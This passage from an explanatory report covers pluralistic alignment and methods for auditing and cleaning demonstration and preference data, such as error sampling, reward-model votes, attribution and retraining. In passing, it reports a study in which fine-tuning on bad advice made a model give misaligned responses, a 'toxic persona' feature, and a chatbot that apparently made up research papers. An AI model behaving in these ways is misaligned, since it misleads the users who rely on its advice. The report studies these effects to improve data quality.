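All three leave out the other five demonstrators' advice, so the developer has to remove the mistakes first.

Each aim needs different training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on unmerged demonstrations comes close to the distributional aim when the model is sampled at a temperature of 1. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a person asking for advice would get one of two views by chance. For steering, the prompt in each demonstration has to describe the perspective that the response takes. The developer also has to limit which perspectives users can request, since someone could ask for the perspective that warfarin doesn't matter.

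A model trained on ten one-sided demonstrations has no examples of a response that presents both sides, so keeping all ten isn't enough for Overton pluralism. Someone has to write such responses, or the developer has to reward the model for producing them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach with a single small model. An earlier system used one model to summarise the combined output of several others, each representing a community. Ordinary chatbots may already achieve some Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that their longer answers typically include a few different perspectives.

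#### Whose distribution to match

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that a claim of pluralism means little until the developer says whose views the model should represent. They also show that a model can match a population's overall views while misrepresenting the groups within it. To apply this to the warfarin case, suppose doctors and patients each make up half of the population, and 80% of doctors but only 20% of patients would press the friend. A model that reversed these figures would still match the overall 50%, but it would misrepresent each group by 60 percentage points.

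Wu and Bodhwani examined 70 works and found 29 that stated both an aim and a real population to compare with. Only four of those addressed Overton pluralism, and none tested it for a particular country or subgroup. Overton pluralism therefore has the least evidence of the three aims, though it is the most natural one for a chatbot that gives advice.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues compared several of these choices in preference training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated the toxicity of five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. This produced 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, or about three per response. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses.

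The researchers prepared the ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' toxicity from 0 to 1. The number of labels for full consensus is estimated from the overall rate of disagreement.

| Method | Labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
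| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, because keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. But the datasets differed greatly in size, and they didn't repeat the comparison with equal amounts of data. Requiring full consensus left about 5% as many labels as keeping every rating, which could explain much of its poor result.

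Averaging may have done better than majority voting because majority voting works badly with three people and five options. If three people give ratings of 1, 4 and 5, there is no majority, and the method picks one of the ratings at random. Two people who disagree always tie. Majority voting must often have amounted to keeping one person's rating, and those two methods scored almost the same. Dataset size is a less likely explanation, because averaging and majority voting both give one label per response, though the number of pairs that DPO trains on could still differ.

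Averaging did about as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it also merges them into one label. The results are therefore good evidence for using everyone's ratings but weak evidence for preserving disagreement. Lower toxicity does not show that a model represents more views either, since a model that gave every user the same polite answer could also score well.

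## Auditing a demonstration dataset

A company that wants to remove its demonstrators' mistakes but keep their views has to find out how much of each is in its data. A thorough audit starts with records of who the demonstrators were and what the company told them. Experts then review a random sample, other demonstrators answer some of the prompts again, and software searches the remaining data for likely errors. Finally, the company measures the values in the data and retrains the model on a corrected version to see whether the model improves. Most published audits cover comparisons or labels instead of free-text demonstrations, and several use the same dataset, HH-RLHF.

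### Records, random samples and repeats

A company has to keep records during the work, because it can rarely reconstruct them later. For each demonstration, it needs to record a code for the writer, the date, the version of the instructions and the writer's relevant training. It could then see that demonstrators 7, 8 and 9 all followed the guideline about a reassuring tone, and check other responses written under that guideline. Public preference data rarely includes enough information for this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that timestamps are often available and rater codes sometimes are. Records of breaks, workload and what a rater had read beforehand are usually missing.

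The expert review needs a random sample, since the error rate among suspicious-looking examples doesn't apply to the rest. If a share $p$ of the dataset is wrong, the chance of drawing $n$ examples with no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 examples, this is about 1%. The table gives the same limit for other results.

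| Errors in 300 random examples | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong examples in a dataset of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 60 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 95 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 155 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 335 |

These limits assume that the experts notice every error. If they notice only 80%, a clean sample still allows an error rate of 1.25%, or 75 wrong examples in 6,000. Ruling out as few as six would take a clean sample of about 2,400.

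A random sample can also miss a rare subject. If 12 of the 6,000 demonstrations concern mechanical heart valves, a sample of 300 has a 54% chance of containing none of them. For subjects where a mistake is dangerous, the company should review every demonstration it can find, but keep those results separate from the random sample's.

Reviewers also need more options than "right" and "wrong". In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three people re-annotate 160 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Unlike the original annotators, they could rate both responses good or both bad, and they explained their choices. Where they disagreed, the researchers attributed 94% of cases to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds, and only 2% to clear mislabelling. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether a demonstration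 contains a factual error and whether they would have given different advice.

The company could get a rough measure of how much demonstrators differ by asking a second person to answer 300 of the 6,000 prompts, which adds 5% to the number of responses it pays for. If a reader finds the same advice in 240 of the 300 pairs, agreement is 80%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. A specialist can then start with the 60 pairs that differ. Where possible, the second writer should work without the first one's guideline, because a mistake caused by a shared guideline would look like agreement.

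### Searching for likely errors

Reviewing a random sample gives an error rate but finds only a few of the errors. Search methods rank the whole dataset so that reviewers can start with the most suspicious examples.

#### Disagreement among models

Yeh and colleagues scored HH-RLHF with eight public reward models and counted how many agreed with each human choice. All eight agreed with the human choice on 37% of comparisons, between four and seven on another 37%, between one and three on 19%, and none on 7%.

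When all eight models and the re-annotators disagreed with the original choice, the example was clearly mislabelled in 64% of cases. In one case, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred a response that suggested board games again. Unanimous disagreement is therefore a fairly good sign of an error, while a split among the models often reflects a difficult or subjective comparison. But models trained on similar text can share a misconception, so a unanimous vote can also be wrong.

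#### Conflicts with similar examples

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, search for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each comparison, they find the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They then measure how probable a language model considers the recorded label, first without help and then after it has seen one of these neighbours as a worked example. The change is

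$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the comparison, $y_i$ its label, and $x_j$ and $y_j$ the neighbour and its label. If the neighbour lowers the label's probability from 50% to 10%, the change is −1.6.

The researchers average this over the neighbours, adjust for the typical value among similar prompts, and flag extreme values in both directions. A very negative value means the label conflicts with its neighbours. A very positive value usually means the model initially gave the label such a low probability that almost any example raised it.

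One audit of HH-RLHF flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training comparisons and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro assess each one beside its most contradictory neighbour. Gemini judged the flagged comparison to be the wrong one in 32.4% of cases, against 14.9% for comparisons chosen at random, so reviewers would find errors about twice as often in the flagged set. But if 14.9% of the whole dataset is wrong by Gemini's standard, it has about 24,000 errors, and the flagged set contained only about 2,750 of them. A search like this can miss most of the errors, so it doesn't replace a random sample.

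#### Training loss

A wrong example often keeps a high loss during training, because the model learns patterns that many examples share before it memorises exceptions. Song and colleagues trained a Qwen model on HH-RLHF with DPO and compared the loss on clean examples with the loss on examples that Gemini had confirmed as errors. After 100 steps, the average losses were almost the same. After 1,200 steps, they were 0.955 for the errors and 0.543 for the clean examples. A model with no preference between two responses has a loss of 0.693, so on many of the errors the trained model had learned to prefer the response that the annotator rejected.

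Loss halfway through training ranked confirmed errors slightly better than the neighbour method did (an AUC of 0.706 against 0.657) and took a similar amount of computation, but the company has to start training before the audit. Loss is also high for unusual wording, difficult subjects and minority views, so a high value is only a reason to read the example.

#### Attribution to single examples

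*Training-data attribution* starts from a behaviour of the trained model and estimates which examples contributed to it. If $\phi$ measures the behaviour, the estimated effect of giving example $m$ slightly more weight is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_m)$$

Here $\ell(z_m)$ is the loss on that example and $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. Giving the example more weight changes the parameters by $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell$, and multiplying this by the gradient of $\phi$ gives the change in behaviour. For a large model, $H$ is too big to calculate, so researchers approximate it or just compare the directions of the two gradients.

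*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* tests this on free-text demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained the model again.

| Examples removed | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most estimated influence | About 40% |
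| The 20% with the least estimated influence | Almost 55% |

The estimates contain information, because removing the same number of examples had opposite effects depending on which ones were removed. But removing the most influential fifth still left a badly misaligned model, so attribution is better for investigating a dataset than for repairing it.

A harmfulness classifier was better than attribution at finding bad advice. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, it separated the two almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.917 for attribution). Attribution is more useful when a model behaves badly and nobody can see why from reading the data. But the researchers couldn't fully explain what made some examples more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but the correlation was moderate.

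The results also depend on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. A company that changes its base model would have to repeat the analysis.

### When three judges check the same labels

Song and colleagues also audited the HH-RLHF test split, which researchers use to evaluate reward models. They flagged 450 of its 8,552 pairs, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. In one of these, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive. The annotator preferred a response that suggested trying to drive as a test and rejected one that offered to call an Uber.

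The researchers then gave the same pairs to two other models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38.

The paper attributes the judges' differences mainly to strictness. The three judges found a wrong label in 38%, 35% and 25% of the 448 pairs that all of them judged. If they differed only in strictness, the other two would have confirmed nearly every error found by the judge with the 25% rate, and all three would have agreed on more than 100 pairs. If each judge had picked pairs independently at these rates, all three would have picked the same pair about 15 times. The actual count was 38, which is closer to the estimate for independent picks. Part of the shortfall from 100 may come from judges blaming different members of the same pair.

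The agreement rates also suggest that the judges disagree a good deal about which labels are wrong, even with instructions to ignore close calls. Any two judges agreed on 60–68% of pairs, but chance alone would produce 53–57%, so Cohen's kappa is at most about 0.3. A company could correct the 38 unanimous cases with some confidence, but it should have people review the other 153.

Song and colleagues also asked three other language models which response was better. These models disagreed with the human label on 35–39% of all test pairs, but on 73–83% of the 191 errors and 87–95% of the 38. This partly supports the judges, but the models and judges may share biases, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody asked people to recheck the labels. The search also favours labels that a model finds improbable, and even on flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared, the three models disagreed with the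 human label 53–61% of the time.

Other audits of related data report quite different percentages. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 safety datasets, some of which came from Anthropic's data. Yeh and colleagues found that fewer than half of the reward models agreed with the recorded choice in 26% of HH-RLHF comparisons. That figure isn't an error rate, because it includes subjective comparisons and pairs of equally bad responses. An audit should define exactly what it counts as an error before reporting a percentage.

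### Measuring values and annotators

A dataset can be free of errors and still lean strongly one way. A company can check for this by applying the stance measure from *Value Drifts* to its demonstrations on each topic. If 60 of 100 demonstrations support a position, the standard error of that share is about five percentage points. Breaking the results down by writer would show whether many writers share the leaning or a few prolific ones produced it. A company with access to a model's internals can also look for the "toxic persona" feature, which became more active in GPT-4o when only 5% of the training data was deliberately wrong.

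#### What a reward model has absorbed

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measure values in a reward model instead. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated how much each feature adds to the reward:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for each prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the feature's *imprint*. Because of the baseline, the estimate depends on differences between two responses to the same prompt.

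The researchers compared a public reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF with an earlier version trained without it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model seems to have learned largely what the dataset's creators intended.

The later reward model scored the rejected response higher on 26% of the pairs it had trained on. On the pairs where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with it too, when it rated one response above the other. The human choices on these pairs could be errors, or the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could share a bias. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses equally helpful and harmless in 73% of all pairs, so many of the human choices may have been close to arbitrary.

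The researchers also had a model rewrite 1% of the dataset in a different style, and analysed the pairs whose marks for helpfulness and harmlessness hadn't changed. The reward model's agreement with people on these pairs fell from 74% to 71%. Making a rejected response sound more positive raised the odds of a new disagreement by about 12%. A company could use this test to check whether its data has taught a reward model to prefer a cheerful tone. The main weakness is that some marks changed when a different language model assigned them.

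#### The rules annotators follow

Annotators may also follow rules that nobody gave them. Asking them for their reasons can reveal these rules, but it takes a lot of time. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, infer the rules from labels instead. They describe each conversation by the concepts it contains, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". They then look for combinations of concepts that predict each annotator's "unsafe" labels, and compare these rules with ones inferred from experts' labels.

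In a controlled test, GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference. The rules it inferred for five language models acting as annotators predicted 71–83% of new labels.

They then applied the method to DICES-350, one of the sets of human safety ratings from the Dawid–Skene comparison. The instructions asked annotators to rate the chatbot's response, but some misread the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote. This may help explain why the Dawid–Skene model rated these annotators so poorly on safe conversations, a result Kohli attributed to legitimate disagreement.

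Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't settle either case, so the company would need to decide what it wants and rewrite the instructions.

The researchers also compared demographic groups. For instance, college-educated annotators considered it unsafe for the chatbot to suggest tea for a cough, while those with less education didn't. Such findings are leads to follow up, since with 350 conversations and a long list of concepts, some could easily be coincidences. The researchers note that some rules unique to a group were just different descriptions of conversations on which both groups agreed.

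#### Changes in the annotator's state

The same person may judge differently after hours of reading about abuse or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain might come to favour responses that validate the user immediately and without conditions. If a fraction $f$ of judgments come from raters in such a state, and the state changes the chance of preferring a response by $\delta$, the recorded preference becomes

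$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 20\%$ and $\delta = 15$ points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. In the idealised theory of preference training, with an even starting split and a penalty weight of 0.1, a model trained on this preference would give the favoured response 77% of the time. Adding raters who work under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

This is a hypothesis, and the researchers report no results. Most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderators, not people who compare chatbot responses. The researchers propose a pilot that would give 200 prompts to three versions of one public model and measure the emotional language in the responses. The pilot could show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether the raters' state caused any difference.

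A company with its own annotators could run a more direct test by randomising the order of prompts, repeating some early and late in a shift, and checking whether the same person's answers change in a consistent direction. The test would also work for demonstrators if a reader classified their responses without knowing when they were written.

### Retraining on corrected data

Retraining shows whether the corrections affect the model. Song and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on four versions of HH-RLHF and measured how often each resulting model ranked test pairs correctly. The last column covers the 142 test pairs whose labels they confirmed were wrong and reversed.

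| Training data | Original test labels | Repaired test labels | 142 reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.8% |
| Confirmed errors reversed or deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.4% |
| Nearly all flagged pairs deleted, without a judge | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.5% |

The gains on the full test sets are around half a point at most, and chance could explain much of that. A second model trained on the third version scored 68.55% on the original labels, 0.1 points above the uncleaned version.

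A fairer comparison started from the same partly trained model and continued training it five times on the repaired data and five times on the uncleaned data. Repairing the data raised average accuracy on the repaired test by only 0.15 points. On the 142 reversed labels, it raised accuracy by 3.6 points, or about five pairs, and every run on the repaired data beat every run on the uncleaned data. The corrections seem to help with similar errors but hardly change the model otherwise. The same judge chose the corrections for both training and testing, which probably favours the repaired data.

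None of the versions was a control with the same number of pairs deleted at random. A company should include one, because deleting data can change a model even if the deleted examples were correct. It should also train each version several times.

#### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on the preferred responses, as if they were demonstrations, then applied DPO. They scored the results with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table covers three ways of finding unreliable comparisons, each combined with either removing those comparisons or flipping their labels.

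| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward models trained on the same data, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
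| Reward models trained on the same data, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

Removing comparisons after a majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the reward on all four datasets. It also raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method. But across all 13 methods, cleaning lowered the reward in 30 of 52 cases, so a company can't assume that cleaning improves a dataset.

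The researchers also report how often the cleaned model's response won or tied against the uncleaned model's, with GPT-4o as the judge. Most of these rates exceed 50%, but ties count as successes, so a rate above 50% doesn't by itself show that the cleaned model is better. If two equally good models tied on 20% of prompts, each would score 60%.

Removing marked comparisons worked better than flipping them in 16 of 20 head-to-head tests. Flipping helps only if the rejected response is good. Yeh and Li examined 50 comparisons in HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had marked, and many had vague prompts, such as a greeting, which flipping doesn't fix.

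There was one exception, on HH-RLHF. When all the reward models disagreed with the annotator, flipping the label gave a higher reward (6.84) than removing the pair (6.28). This fits the earlier audit, in which Yeh and colleagues found the most mislabelling in these cases. Their cleaning method flipped the labels in this group, kept most of the subjective comparisons, and removed a group in which both responses were often bad. The model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time, though the test used only 100 prompts.

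The benchmark's main limitation is that nobody knows which comparisons were really wrong, so, as Yeh and Li acknowledge, they can't measure how many good examples a method deletes. In addition, the most successful method removes data that reward models rate poorly, and another reward model then scores the result. Part of the gain could come from scoring biases that these models share.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

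Some of these methods work on free-text demonstrations with little change, while others depend on having two responses to compare.

| Method | Use on demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Random sample with expert review | Works directly, but reviewers have to check several claims in each response |
| Vote among reward models | Needs a second response to the same prompt, which a model could write |
| Conflicts with similar examples | Possible, but a response's probability also depends on its length and style |
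| Training loss | Works directly, but unusual wording raises the loss too |
| Attribution | Works directly, and the bad-advice study used demonstrations |
| Flipping | Impossible without a rejected response, so someone has to write or choose a replacement |
| Feature imprints | Possible with counts of features in the responses, but these don't show what annotators rejected |
| Inferred annotator rules | Needs many people to answer the same prompts, and a reader to label what they wrote |

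Iterative label refinement, which replaces a demonstration when an annotator prefers a model's answer, is the closest equivalent to flipping.

Song and colleagues also ran a test on HelpSteer2, which is closer to demonstration data because it grades single responses. They searched the 8,433 top-graded responses for ones that, when shown to the model as examples, made similar top-graded responses less probable. They then looked for a similar response with a low grade and asked Gemini whether both had the same fault despite their different grades. Gemini found this contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs, compared with 4 of 70 random pairs. In one pair, an annotator gave full marks to a list of research papers that the chatbot had apparently made up, while another annotator gave a low grade to similar invented evidence. The search relied on the low grade to reveal the problem, and ordinary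 demonstration datasets have no grades.

### How cleaning deletes minority views

The automatic searches are all more likely to flag an unusual answer than a common one. Suppose that in 100 demonstrations about a friend who wants to stop her medication, 60 recommend pressing her and 40 recommend respecting her decision. If a filter removes the 20 least typical answers and they all come from the minority, the split becomes 75/25. If the company removes the least typical fifth again, and those also come from the minority, the split becomes 94/6, and the company has nearly eliminated an ordinary disagreement without correcting any mistakes.

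Song and colleagues protect rare prompts by exempting about 1.5% of the dataset from deletion. A prompt qualifies if it is among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other prompt. This keeps unusual subjects in the data but doesn't protect an unusual answer to a common question. Examples from demonstrators 4 and 5 would have many neighbours, most with answers that disagree with theirs.

Running the filter without a judge also removes data worth keeping. Gemini rated 4,969 of the 8,485 flagged training comparisons it assessed as consistent with their neighbours. The version of the dataset filtered without a judge left out nearly all of these, but the loss did not show up in accuracy on the test labels, which mostly measures agreement with the most common view.

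Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules inferred from underrepresented groups to those inferred from the majority. But the added rules can only mark more conversations as unsafe, so they would not help a group that finds the majority too cautious.

A company can reduce the damage from cleaning by deleting demonstrations only for reasons someone can check, such as a medical error a cardiologist can confirm. It should also measure the share of demonstrations that take each stance before and after cleaning. If the share of medically sound responses that respect the friend's decision falls from 40% to 25%, the company should read the deleted responses before it trains the model.
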